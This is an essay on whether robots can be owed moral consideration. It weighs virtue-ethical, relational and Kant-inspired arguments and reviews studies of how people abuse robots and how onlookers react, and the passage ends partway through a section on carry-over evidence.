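# Virtue ethics and relational ethics as grounds for treating robots as moral patients

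## What it means to owe something to a robot

In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics, which Google had bought two years earlier, posted a YouTube video of Spot, a new 160-pound robot that walks on four legs and looks much like a dog. In the video, Spot walks down an office corridor, a man kicks it, and its legs move rapidly to keep it standing. The video ends with a notice that no robots were harmed. The MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* explains that the company wanted to show that the robot could regain its balance. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) described several employees kicking Spot in the side and smiling while it caught itself. A reporter at The Independent thought the whirr of the motors sounded a little like whimpering.

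Many viewers disliked it anyway. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) quotes one who tweeted that the company should "stop kicking those poor robots" and another who wrote "Poor Spot!" People on Reddit called the video "rude". The animal rights organisation PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. Within days CNN asked whether it is cruel to kick a robot dog. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, answered that "the only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain" (reposted in Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?*, 2015).

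Nobody in this exchange claimed that Spot could feel pain. One of the Reddit users CNNMoney quoted knew that the robot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". This is puzzling because guilt is normally about having wronged somebody, and if the robot feels nothing, it is unclear whom or what the kick wrongs.

Two families of moral theory try to explain what we might owe a robot without assuming that it has feelings. Virtue ethics focuses on the character of the person who kicks the robot, while relational ethics focuses on the relationship between them. Both are minority approaches in a young literature. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) report a 2020 search of academic databases that found 294 works on whether robots, programs and other artificial entities deserve moral consideration. They classed 23 of these as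 mainly social-relational and five as mainly virtue-ethical.

### Patients, standing and duties

Philosophers call the one who acts the moral agent and the one acted on the moral patient. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information quoted in Nyholm's *Social Robots and Society* (2023), defines the patient as the receiver of the action. The usual definition is narrower. It says that a moral patient is a being whose treatment can be right or wrong for that being's own sake. A baby is a moral patient although it is not yet a moral agent, and most people would now count a dog as a moral patient too.

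Moral standing means counting morally, to any degree and on any ground. Some authors call it moral status or moral considerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has this status if and only if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, illustrates "for its own sake" by comparing a person with a painting. Someone may well have a duty not to damage either, but only the person matters for their own sake.

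There are two main accounts of what it means for a being to count morally. Utilitarians judge acts by the overall balance of welfare they produce, so for them a being counts when its welfare is included in that balance. Non-utilitarians hold that there are reasons to act for the being's sake, and that these reasons can conflict with producing the best overall balance. On their view, anyone who ignores such reasons wrongs the being and fails to do something they owe it. Utilitarians can also speak of owing and wronging, as the same encyclopedia entry points out, but they don't need to. The question of what people owe a robot therefore comes mostly from the non-utilitarian tradition.

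Most accounts of moral standing rely on the idea of an interest. A being has an interest in something if that thing can make matters go better or worse for it. Its intrinsic interests are its own stake in what happens to it, as distinct from other people's stake in it. A car runs badly without oil, which is a nuisance to the driver, but the car doesn't experience the lack of oil. *Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Paintings and cars don't meet the first condition.

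Philosophers usually think that having intrinsic interests requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The word sometimes means consciousness in general, or intelligence in popular writing, but here it has the narrower meaning, so a machine could be very intelligent without being sentient.

A direct duty is a duty to a being itself, so whoever breaks it wrongs that being. An indirect duty concerns a being, but we owe it to somebody else or to ourselves. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, distinguishes duties *to* animals from duties merely *regarding* them. The duty not to kick a dog is direct when the reason for it is that kicking hurts the dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* illustrates indirect duties with the duty not to destroy an old tree in the town square for fun. We owe that duty to the many people who care about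 the tree and would be upset by its destruction.

Theories can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about whom it wrongs. Regan imagines a neighbour who kicks your dog. Someone who believes only in indirect duties to animals can agree that the neighbour has done wrong, but will say that he has wronged you, by upsetting you or damaging your property. Kant held a view of this general type, treating duties about animals as indirect duties to humanity. Regan rejects all such views and holds that the neighbour wrongs the dog.

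Indirect duties can be strong. Burning the only copy of a great novel is plausibly much worse than treading on a snail, even if only the snail has moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status makes the general point that one cannot infer a being's status from how wrong it is to harm it. A parent who kills their own child may do something worse than a parent who kills a stranger's child, because of the parent's special tie to the child, yet the two children have the same status. So a person could hold that kicking Spot is seriously wrong without taking a view on whether Spot has any moral standing.

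### The feature-based view

According to the feature-based view, a being's moral standing depends on its own features, so one has to find out whether it has the relevant feature before deciding whether it has standing. Authors disagree about which feature is relevant. In the literature Harris and Anthis reviewed, sentience or consciousness seemed to come up most often, but other authors proposed autonomy, self-control, rationality or the capacity for moral reasoning.

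If the relevant feature is sentience, nobody has a direct duty to a robot that can't feel anything good or bad, however lifelike its movements are and however much its whirring sounds like a whimper. Nothing goes well or badly from such a robot's own point of view, so it has no intrinsic interests on which a duty to it could rest. This reasoning doesn't rule out indirect duties. Nor does it rule out direct duties to future machines, since a robot that could suffer would have moral standing for the same reason as an animal that can. Nyholm reports that most authors doubt that current robots have sentience or any other relevant feature, but that several, including Joanna Bryson, Thomas Metzinger, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, think people could one day build robots that do.

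Some authors still base moral consideration on the robot itself but set weaker requirements. John Danaher holds that if a robot consistently behaves like beings with moral status, people should give it moral consideration, whether or not anyone can establish that it has an inner life. Nyholm calls this a kind of ethical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by conversation alone. Robert Sparrow holds that it can be enough for a robot, or what someone does to it, to *represent* something of moral importance. Nyholm groups both positions with the feature-based ones, since Danaher starts from what the robot imitates and Sparrow from what it represents.

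Philosophers routinely call a thing's features its "properties", and much of the debate about robots is over "morally relevant properties". In law and everyday speech, "property" means what someone owns, and robots are property in that sense too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes autonomy as a property that a being needs if its interests are to count directly, and a few paragraphs later discusses people's duties towards private property. Küster and colleagues mean the legal sense when they write that robots unsettle the distinction between "persons" and "property". From here on, "feature" means a characteristic of a thing and "property" means only something that somebody owns.

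### Virtue ethics and relational ethics

Virtue ethics is one of the three main approaches in modern moral philosophy. It centres on character, while the other two centre on duties and consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways and for certain reasons. Honest people avoid lying because it is dishonest, and they also dislike dishonesty in others and prefer honest friends. Such a disposition runs deeper than a habit like drinking tea, and nobody should infer it from a single act. Habits still help form character, because what people do repeatedly tends to shape what they are disposed to do and feel. Aristotle held that good dispositions also need *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it. A kind child means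 well but often makes a mess of things, not knowing what will help. An adult with practical wisdom knows, for instance, when a friend needs to hear a painful truth. A virtue ethicist watching the video asks what sort of person kicks Spot, in what spirit, and what sort of person someone becomes by doing it regularly.

Relational ethics starts with how people actually deal with a thing, whereas the feature-based view first asks what the thing is and then how to treat it. The best-known relational authors are Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Gunkel, as quoted by Harris and Anthis, holds that what counts is how an entity "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances". Coeckelbergh's *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) takes a relational and historical approach and stresses the role of language and appearance in moral thinking. The relational approach applies most readily to social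 robots, which engineers build to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A standard example is Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, whose responses some people find soothing. When Sony stopped supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO in 2014, some Japanese owners took this to mean that their pets would die, and people held funerals for the machines. Relational authors treat such conduct as part of the evidence about robots' moral status. Spot's makers built it to cross rough ground, so it hardly qualifies as a social robot, but viewers responded to it as if it were one.

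### Two readings of "treating a robot as a moral patient"

The claim that people should treat robots as moral patients can mean that robots are moral patients and people owe them something, or that people should behave *as if* they owed robots something, for reasons that concern themselves or third parties. Both views might lead to the same conduct. One person might refrain from kicking Spot for Spot's sake and another for the sake of their own character, but they would disagree about whom a kick would wrong.

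The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status distinguishes reasons to treat a being well for its own sake from reasons to do so for the sake of others. It considers the proposal that society should treat all human beings as having full moral status, even if some do not, because a simple rule is hard to misunderstand and protects those who do. That might be an excellent reason for the rule, but it would be a reason for the sake of others, so it would not show that every human being has full moral status. Virtue ethics is harder to place. Some virtue ethicists hold that people should avoid harming animals because harming them is incompatible with good character, and the entry records a disagreement over whether such a reason can ever be for the animal's sake.

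Authors on robots differ in the same way, and their main claims do not always make clear which reading they intend. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, combine virtue ethics with a theory of social recognition, the mutual process in which two parties treat each other as social partners. They argue that people should credit social robots as moral patients. They also deny that robots have rights or intrinsic dignity, and they write that dealings with robots may involve obligations which are not necessarily obligations *towards* the robots. These claims seem to conflict only if "moral patient" has its usual meaning. They set out to settle whether actions that affect "or simply target" social robots are ethically significant rather than neutral. A robot can be a patient in that thin sense, close to Floridi's, while nobody owes it anything. Harris and Anthis chose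 the phrase "moral consideration" for its breadth, and it similarly need not attribute intrinsic moral value to anything.

In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow judges only the agent. He holds that viciousness towards a robot is real viciousness and can reveal something about a person's character even if it doesn't affect how they later treat people or animals. This does not imply that the robot has been wronged.

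Relational authors come closer to the first reading, because they give an account of what moral standing is and how a robot might come to have it. Chris Wareham draws on the southern African idea of Ubuntu, that people become persons through other persons. He even holds that social robots could become persons in the same way, if people treated them as persons and welcomed them into the moral community. Vincent Müller rejects all of this. In Nyholm's summary, Müller holds that a person can no more wrong a social robot than a pencil or a toaster, though they might wrong an owner who is attached to the robot.

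## The argument that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people

One explanation of why kicking Spot is wrong is that someone who gets used to kicking a thing that seems hurt may find it easier to kick a person. Several writers on technology have used this argument to defend protection for robots that feel nothing. They take it from what the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote about animals.

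### Kant on cruelty to animals

Kant thought that people have duties only to human beings, themselves included. *The Metaphysics of Morals*, as quoted in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, defines a duty to any subject as "moral necessitation by that subject's will". Kant reasoned that only a person has the kind of will that can bind somebody else, so nobody can owe anything to a dog, even though dogs feel pain. He writes in the same book that people who believe otherwise confuse a duty regarding a being with a duty toward it. Regan draws the same distinction.

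Kant still held that cruelty to animals is wrong, because it dulls a person's compassion for their suffering and so gradually weakens a natural disposition that helps people behave morally towards one another. The cruel person therefore breaks a duty to himself. On Kant's view, people may slaughter animals painlessly and work them hard, though not beyond their strength. They should abhor agonising experiments done for mere speculation when they could reach the same end without them. Kant thought that even gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service is, strictly, a duty to oneself.

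Kant's lectures on ethics, which survive in students' notes, contain the example that later authors quote most. A man shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant holds that the man fails in no duty to the dog but damages the humane feelings he ought to show to other people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". According to *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, the lectures base this indirect duty on an analogy between animals and human beings. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004) points out that the passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised.

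Scholars disagree about why the cruelty is wrong. On the traditional reading of Kant, it is wrong only because it makes a person more likely to violate duties to other human beings. *Brutalisation Argument*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, illustrates this with William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which Tom Nero starts by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer. Toby Svoboda thinks Kant made a stronger claim, that cruelty violates a person's duty to increase their own moral perfection. Cruelty would then be wrong even if no human being ever suffered as a result. The argument about robots comes from the traditional reading.

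Kant applied similar reasoning to things that feel nothing. He condemned the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants, because it weakens people's ability to love something without wanting to use it. But this reason depends on the beauty of natural things, so it is hard to extend to a machine like Spot.

### The robot version

Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reconstructs the argument for robots. He takes the feature-based view for granted, with sentience as the relevant feature, and assumes that robots lack it. His main premise is that people who regularly treat "sentient-like" robots badly become more likely to treat human beings badly. Sentient-like robots are robots that look and behave like sentient beings, and treating one badly means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral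 standing. Flattery's defence of this premise involves three separate claims, so the whole argument is easier to judge when written out at greater length:

1. Sentient-like robots trigger some of the moral reactions, such as sympathy and reluctance to cause pain, that people have towards one another. (Empirical)
2. People who regularly suppress these reactions when dealing with robots weaken them. (Empirical)
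3. People whose reactions have weakened in this way are more likely to treat other people badly. (Empirical)
4. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat other people badly. (Moral)
5. Therefore, people ought to avoid regularly treating sentient-like robots badly. (Conclusion)

Together, the three empirical premises make a claim about carry-over, the effect of how someone treats robots on how they later treat people or animals. Flattery assumes the moral premise without arguing for it, and he means it as a duty that other considerations can outweigh. Because the second premise concerns what people do regularly, the argument gives little reason to object to someone kicking a robot once. To support legal protection for robots, the argument would need a further moral premise, that the danger to people is serious enough to justify restricting what they may do with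 a machine.

Kate Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explored whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. She reads Kant as saying that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and she thinks this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions" (quoted in Flattery). Paula Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, notes that Darling also cites many American states' abuse-reporting laws, which recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse.

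Darling's second argument rests on people's attachment to robots and does not depend on anyone becoming crueller. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes her suggestion that society may want to protect animals, whatever their capacities, "because of our personal attachments to them". People bond with social robots too, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* gives this as the reason for discussing protections for them. Darling is cautious about the Kantian argument. The MIT Alumni Association reports her asking what cruelty to lifelike robots does to people, which she treats as a question nobody can answer yet.

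David Levy, whose 2009 article Sweeney quotes, is more worried about the example people set. He expects people to feel affection for humanlike robots and regard them as having rights, and he believes the way a person treats such a robot shows others how to treat human beings. Children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept the same behaviour towards people. This version doesn't depend on the second premise, because the child learns a bad lesson without suppressing any sympathy. Levy also rejects the comparison with animals, on the ground that animals can suffer and robots cannot.

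### Knowing that the robot feels nothing

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio raise the same difference as an objection to indirect arguments in general. Flattery answers that the animal's suffering was never Kant's reason for kindness to it. Kant's argument depends only on people responding to signs of suffering, and drawing on the same habits whether they respond to a dog or a person. A robot that gives similar signs could then affect those habits too.

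A better objection from Sweeney is that people believe an animal's cries come from pain and a robot's do not, so someone who smashes robots is not getting used to hurting anything they take to be sentient. A parent who hits a crashed laptop in frustration does not teach a child to hit people. Sweeney thinks hitting a robot would be different only if we thought of robots as like people in at least some respects.

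Sweeney also rejects the comparison between robots and domestic animals. She proposes instead what she calls fictional dualism, in which a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional overlay. The way it moves, looks and communicates encourages people to create a character for it, complete with a mental life. When a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the sofa, its owner may feel much as they would about a gerbil stuck in its running tube. But the owner is pitying a character whose wishes are made up. Nobody can harm the fiction, and the machine underneath has no agency. Cinema audiences who cry over a character's death are often laughing about it minutes later, and Sweeney expects distress at a damaged robot to pass in the same way. She grants that her account shows only that pets may be the wrong guide, and does not by itself settle whether society should protect robots.

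Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on how things appear than on what people believe about them. The people who felt sorry for Spot knew it was a machine, and he cites laboratory studies in which people responded with empathy to robots they almost certainly did not think sentient. This is good evidence for the first premise but gives little support to the next two. A person can feel a twinge of sympathy for a robot against their better judgement, ignore it every time, and still feel as much sympathy for people as before.

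A defender of the argument can accept much of fictional dualism. Pity for a fictional character is still pity, and we cannot infer from how quickly it fades after one film what happens to someone who overrides it every day. A person who beats a robot is also acting, not just watching as a film audience does. Flattery points out that the central claims of Sweeney's account are also empirical, so they need testing as much as his own premises do.

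Flattery considers one more objection from Sparrow, who suggests that abusing a robot can encourage the abuse of people only if it represents the abuse of people. Flattery replies that if people unconsciously represent a human being whenever they smash a humanlike robot, this condition is easy to meet. If they do not, but still have moral reactions to the robot, he thinks the condition is false. The second half of this reply is weak, because Sparrow's condition is about what changes people's later behaviour, and a reaction in the moment is not evidence of such a change.

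### Whether the cruelty carries over

Flattery knows of no study showing that bad treatment of robots causes bad treatment of people, so both sides argue from similar cases. Sweeney considers four ways in which permitting people to harm robots might indirectly harm society. It might desensitise those who do it, give them practice in violence, distress those who see it, or harm children in particular. The first two are claims that how people treat robots carries over to how they treat other people.

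On desensitisation, she accepts that people who mistreat animals may also be prone to mistreat people, but denies that this shows that mistreating animals leads to mistreating people. Another trait, such as a general tendency to aggression, could explain both. Flattery concedes that researchers have not established the direction of causation. He adds that even if such a trait exists, repeated abuse of animals or robots may well entrench it.

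Sweeney also draws a comparison with video games. Politicians and journalists blamed first-person shooter games for several American school shootings at the end of the twentieth century, on what she considers hopelessly weak evidence. She cites studies in which adolescents who play computer games, including violent ones, tend to have good mental health and to be closer to their families. But these findings are correlations too, so by her own standard they don't show that the games do any good. Flattery cites a 2020 resolution of the American Psychological Association that associates violent games with more aggression and less empathy, while granting that nobody has shown a conclusive link to real violence. As he says, no ethics board would approve an experiment to test whether long-term players assault people. He thinks animals are a closer comparison anyway, because robots have bodies, unlike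 characters on a screen.

The idea that people might practise violence on robots also has a precedent in the debate over games. Marcus Schulzke, whom Sweeney quotes, replies that a master of *Guitar Hero*, a game played on a plastic guitar with buttons, will find a real guitar no easier to learn than a novice does. Sweeney admits that this defence works less well for robots, since kicking a robot is physically a lot like kicking a person. She argues instead that the two experiences feel different, because a robot has no warm or sweaty skin and doesn't bleed, and the attacker does not believe they are causing pain. Attacking a robot should therefore not weaken the emotional barrier to hurting a living thing. That may be right, but it is the point in dispute, and she offers no direct evidence for it.

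### From a moral reason to a law

The other two arguments Sweeney answers concern the people who see robot abuse, meaning treatment of a robot that would count as cruelty or assault if done to a person or animal. She replies that millions of people, including children, watch boxing on television. If onlookers' distress were enough to justify banning violence against robots, it would also justify banning violent sports. She agrees that adults should discourage some behaviour in children, but thinks they can do so without the law. For example, she writes that teaching a child to destroy all their teddies in sacrificial ceremonies is legal, though not good parenting. She argues that restrictions on liberty need good evidence of harm, and fears that rights for robots would hold back useful machines such as Paro, which keeps dementia patients company.

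This is a strong argument against legislation but a weaker one against the moral conclusion. A person who refrains from beating their own robot gives up very little, so even a modest chance that the beating would make them more callous might be reason enough to refrain. A ban, by contrast, would limit everyone's freedom, including that of people whom beating a robot would never affect.

Some defenders set the bar for protection much lower. Susan Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, holds that ethical laws must require respectful treatment of things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards each other. Flattery recognises that using the moral premise as a basis for law in this way would seem to justify bans on a third drink and on stressful jobs such as policing. He answers that protection need cover only the most lifelike robots, and that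 every moral theory faces the problem of how much morality to legislate. Both points are fair, but they don't establish how much risk would justify a law.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that rights granted purely for the sake of human beings are not really the robot's rights. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots feel nothing and so have no moral standing. On that assumption, granting rights only for people's sake does not wrong the robot. Critics who dislike this result disagree with the feature-based view, which ties moral standing to features such as the ability to feel.

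Flattery questions why anyone should build such robots. If lifelike robots endanger people by wearing down their sympathy, building fewer of them would protect people more directly and effectively than protecting the robots would. He therefore proposes a "Minimize Sentient Appearance" principle, under which designers should, other things being equal, make robots look and act as little like sentient beings as possible.

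Flattery's principle goes further than a well-known proposal by Margaret Boden and colleagues that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that it does not deceive vulnerable users. A see-through panel over the circuits might satisfy that proposal but not Flattery's principle, because he thinks people react to lifelike behaviour even when they know what is inside. He exempts Roombas because his concern is with involuntary reactions, and people who treat Roombas as pets mostly choose to. Other moral reasons can outweigh the principle, for instance when a robot needs some lifelike features to provide important health care. Kant could not apply a design principle to animals, since people did not design them. But anyone who accepts Darling's Kantian reason for protecting robotic companions has a prior reason to want fewer of them.

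### Consequences and character

People often take the argument for virtue ethics because it mentions what cruelty does to the cruel person. At a talk described in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013), Darling told of a woman who said she would have no problem torturing a robot and wondered whether that made her a bad person. Darling said yes. Tim Davies, a listener from Harvard's Berkman Center, suggested that Darling's arguments were a form of virtue ethics, whereas the law generally forbids things because of their consequences.

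The woman was asking what sort of person she already was, whereas the Kant-inspired argument is about what she might go on to do to other people. Character matters in that argument only because abuse is supposed to weaken sympathy, and weaker sympathy to lead to harm. Anyone who thinks people have duties to each other can accept the moral premise, whether or not they are a utilitarian. But the wrongness of abusing a robot then depends on the effects, so it may differ from one abuser to another. Darling's remark about becoming "inhumane persons" could be about either character or consequences, but her appeal to the link between animal abuse and child abuse is an argument from consequences. Kant himself is harder to place, because on Svoboda's reading the cruel person's failure to improve morally is wrong whatever its effects.

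The two approaches reach different conclusions if mistreating robots does not make people crueler to each other. Sweeney suggests that damaging robots might be a safe way to release aggression. If she is right, and people who smash robots at home are gentler with their families as a result, the fourth premise gives them no reason to stop and perhaps a reason to continue. A virtue ethicist could still think badly of someone who enjoyed it. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, Sparrow doubts the evidence for carry-over and prefers to ask what the treatment of a robot expresses now. That question still applies to a dying man who spends his last hour alone tormenting a robot, even though he will never meet another person.

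## What studies of robot abuse have found

The Kantian argument depends on claims about what people feel towards robots and how acting against those feelings affects people. Three separate questions bear on it: whether people abuse robots at all, whether onlookers react as if someone were being hurt, and whether the way people treat robots changes how they treat people or animals. Researchers have reasonable evidence on the first two. Most of the recent experiments on the third used text chatbots, which have no bodies, and few involved anything like abuse.

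### Whether people abuse robots

Some of the best field evidence comes from a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers from several Japanese institutions patrolled with a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone who blocked its path to step aside, and moved off in the opposite direction if they didn't. Children often blocked it deliberately, especially when they were in groups with no adult watching. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) report in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* that some children also insulted the robot and at times kicked or punched it. The team then built a statistical model to predict when abuse was likely, so that the robot could leave before it started, which reduced the abuse in a real mall.

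Takayuki Kanda, who worked on the mall research, writes in *Moral interaction for social robots* (2023) that most users have received such robots well, while some have bullied them. In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) cite an estimate of 8% for explicit physical abuse from the mall research. They also cite studies of artificial agents more generally, in which verbal abuse made up from 10% to over 40% of what people said.

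*Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* traces the behaviour of nine children who seriously abused a robot, from their first approach until they left it. The researchers divided the process into four stages (approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse) and identified events that fuelled each stage. The study is weak evidence that people lose their inhibitions with practice, as the Kantian argument requires. The researchers selected only children who had reached severe abuse, so the study can't show how many others stop at mild abuse. The escalation also happened within a single encounter, so the study can't show whether children who get carried away in a mall are any less gentle the next day.

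Adults abuse robots too. Strait and colleagues describe hitchBOT, a robot that two researchers designed to travel by hitchhiking. It crossed Canada and toured Germany, but two weeks into its trip through the United States, vandals in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. In 2007, staff at the technology site DVICE hit a Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, smashed it against a table and strangled it until it stopped working. They wanted to see how it would respond, but they also laughed throughout.

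Verbal abuse is easier to count but harder to interpret. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) ran conversations between people and companion chatbots through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as harassment and sexual content. When harmful language first spiked in a conversation, it came overwhelmingly from the user, and the chatbots mostly caught up later. Because the tool classifies words, though, its flags may include jokes as well as attacks.

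Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, think many insults to assistants such as Siri and Alexa may be playful, or a harmless way to release tension, like swearing. Nobody outside Apple, Amazon and Google knows how common the insults are, because the companies do not publish their customers' conversations. Lima and Morisseau also discuss an older study, by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam, of what people typed to a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users insulted it far more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, and De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that the users knew their words were harmless.

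People do abuse robots, but this doesn't show that they are overcoming any reluctance, as the Kantian argument assumes. A child who blocks a robot to find out what it will do may have no sympathy to suppress. To test the assumption, researchers would need to know what people felt while abusing the robot, as well as how often they did it.

### Whether onlookers react as if someone were hurt

There is more evidence about the feelings of people who watch robot abuse. Strait and colleagues write that people who watch abuse feel less empathy when the victim is a robot than when it is a person, that their empathy falls as the robot looks less human, and that a robot's pleas for sympathy generally leave them unmoved. They also cite a 2005 finding by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues that people abuse a robot more readily than a person.

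But people do react to the abuse of robots. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews several older experiments. Bartneck and Jun Hu (2008) found that a robot's intelligence affected people's destructive behaviour towards it, and in other work people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues published an early brain-imaging study of such reactions in 2013. Research of this kind suggests that watching someone abuse a robot produces brain activity similar to that produced by watching someone treat a person violently, though the response to the person is stronger. Similar activity is weak evidence of similar feeling, but it fits with the discomfort people reported over Spot.

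Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own. They recruited 201 people online, with an average age of about 44, and showed each of them one of three videos lasting roughly 35 seconds. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged robot called Spider, one at a time. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot called Two-Foot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by the company Unitree. Software read the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams. Afterwards they rated how human and how eerie the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they felt, and they wrote answers to open questions. These are the average scores Yang and colleagues report:

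| Robot in the video | Perceived humanness | Self-reported anger | Self-reported guilt | Brief facial expressions of anger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-Foot | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Unitree humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers of the two more humanlike robots were clearly angrier than viewers of Spider. Two-Foot also scored highest for eeriness. People often find a machine that looks nearly human more unsettling than one that looks plainly mechanical, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. Yang and colleagues wondered whether eeriness would reduce concern for the robot, but viewers of Two-Foot were just as angry as viewers of the humanoid.

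The other two measures provide weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues write that both humanlike robots provoked significantly more guilt than Spider, but in their pairwise comparisons the difference between the humanoid and Spider did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Facial expressions spiked only for Two-Foot. The average across all viewers was just 0.16 expressions, so at most about one viewer in six showed any, and a few expressive people could account for the result.

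A bigger problem is that the videos differed in more than the robot. Someone who methodically removes a robot's legs could be testing it, as several viewers assumed, while people who laugh as they kick something look like bullies whatever they are kicking. With only one video per robot, nobody can tell how much of the anger came from the robot's shape and how much from the laughter. A better design would show the same person doing the same thing to each robot and include a control video with no rough treatment.

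The written answers are more revealing than the scores. One viewer of Spider wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it," and a viewer of Two-Foot imagined "a small child being bullied". Viewers of Spider tended to discuss whether the machine could feel anything and who owned it, while viewers of the more humanlike robots said more about the people in the video. The 2025 paper's claim that the Unitree robot in particular drew comparisons with animal cruelty is hard to rely on, because the paper first describes that robot as fully humanoid and later as four-legged and animal-like.

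In January 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues published a second analysis, *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, which adds the viewers' moral outlook. The number of participants, their average age, their average anger and the humanness scores all match the 2025 paper, so this appears to be the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

The new analysis uses a questionnaire from moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into five kinds. Yang and colleagues calculated each person's "progressivism" by subtracting their average score for loyalty, authority and purity from their average score for care and fairness, then split the sample in half by this measure. The two halves were almost equally angry, and there was no statistically significant interaction between progressivism and robot type. But the more progressive half reported being more willing to interact physically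 with the robots.

In the body of the paper, people low and high in progressivism both judged the abuser's character when they had watched one of the two humanlike robots. This differs from the abstract, according to which low scorers judged the abuser's character and high scorers thought about the future. A low scorer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" A high scorer thought the abuse showed the people's "inner bully", and another called it disrespectful to one's own character or soul to imitate a bully. Yang and colleagues describe the high scorers' judgements of character as more intense and wider in scope. Viewers of Spider in both groups mostly saw no moral question. Whether people thought about character therefore seems to have depended more on which video they saw than on their politics or moral outlook. Yang and colleagues don't report how many people in each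 group made such judgements, so we can't compare their frequency.

These findings only partly support the claim that lifelike robots trigger the moral reactions people have towards one another. Some viewers plainly felt sorry for the robot, including some who added that it was only a machine, and this is the kind of involuntary response Flattery relies on. But the anger scores are poor evidence for the claim, because a viewer can be angry at a bully without feeling anything for the thing he kicks. The judgements of character are poor evidence for the same reason, since someone who thinks the kicking reflects badly on the kicker may have no sympathy for the robot.

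A machine may not need a humanlike body to attract sympathy. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), participants rated the treatment of a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. They felt least sympathy for the tablet (3.07 on average, against 4.04 for the robot and 3.73 for the speaker), but the difference between the robot and the speaker was not statistically significant. They also rated the speaker as the most mistreated. If a talking speaker can attract this much concern, a rule that protects only the most lifelike robots would miss some devices that provoke it.

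Many viewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment believed in carry-over. One wrote that anybody who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too. Another called it a slippery slope, and expected people who can treat a humanlike machine this way to go on to treat living things the same way. The first viewer took the abuse as a sign of the person's existing character, while the second took it as a cause of later change. Both had only a 35-second video as evidence, but the distinction is important for research on carry-over.

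### Whether the treatment of robots carries over

Strait and colleagues collected the clearest evidence that abusing robots is a sign of a person's character. They searched Twitter for messages to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts, and picked 20 users who had been abusive and 20 who had not. They counted anything dehumanising as abuse, including sexual, racist, insulting or violent remarks. They then coded the 50 tweets each user had posted closest in time to the message to the robot. On average, 15% of these tweets were abusive for users who had abused a robot, compared with 3% for the others, a large difference of more than one standard deviation.

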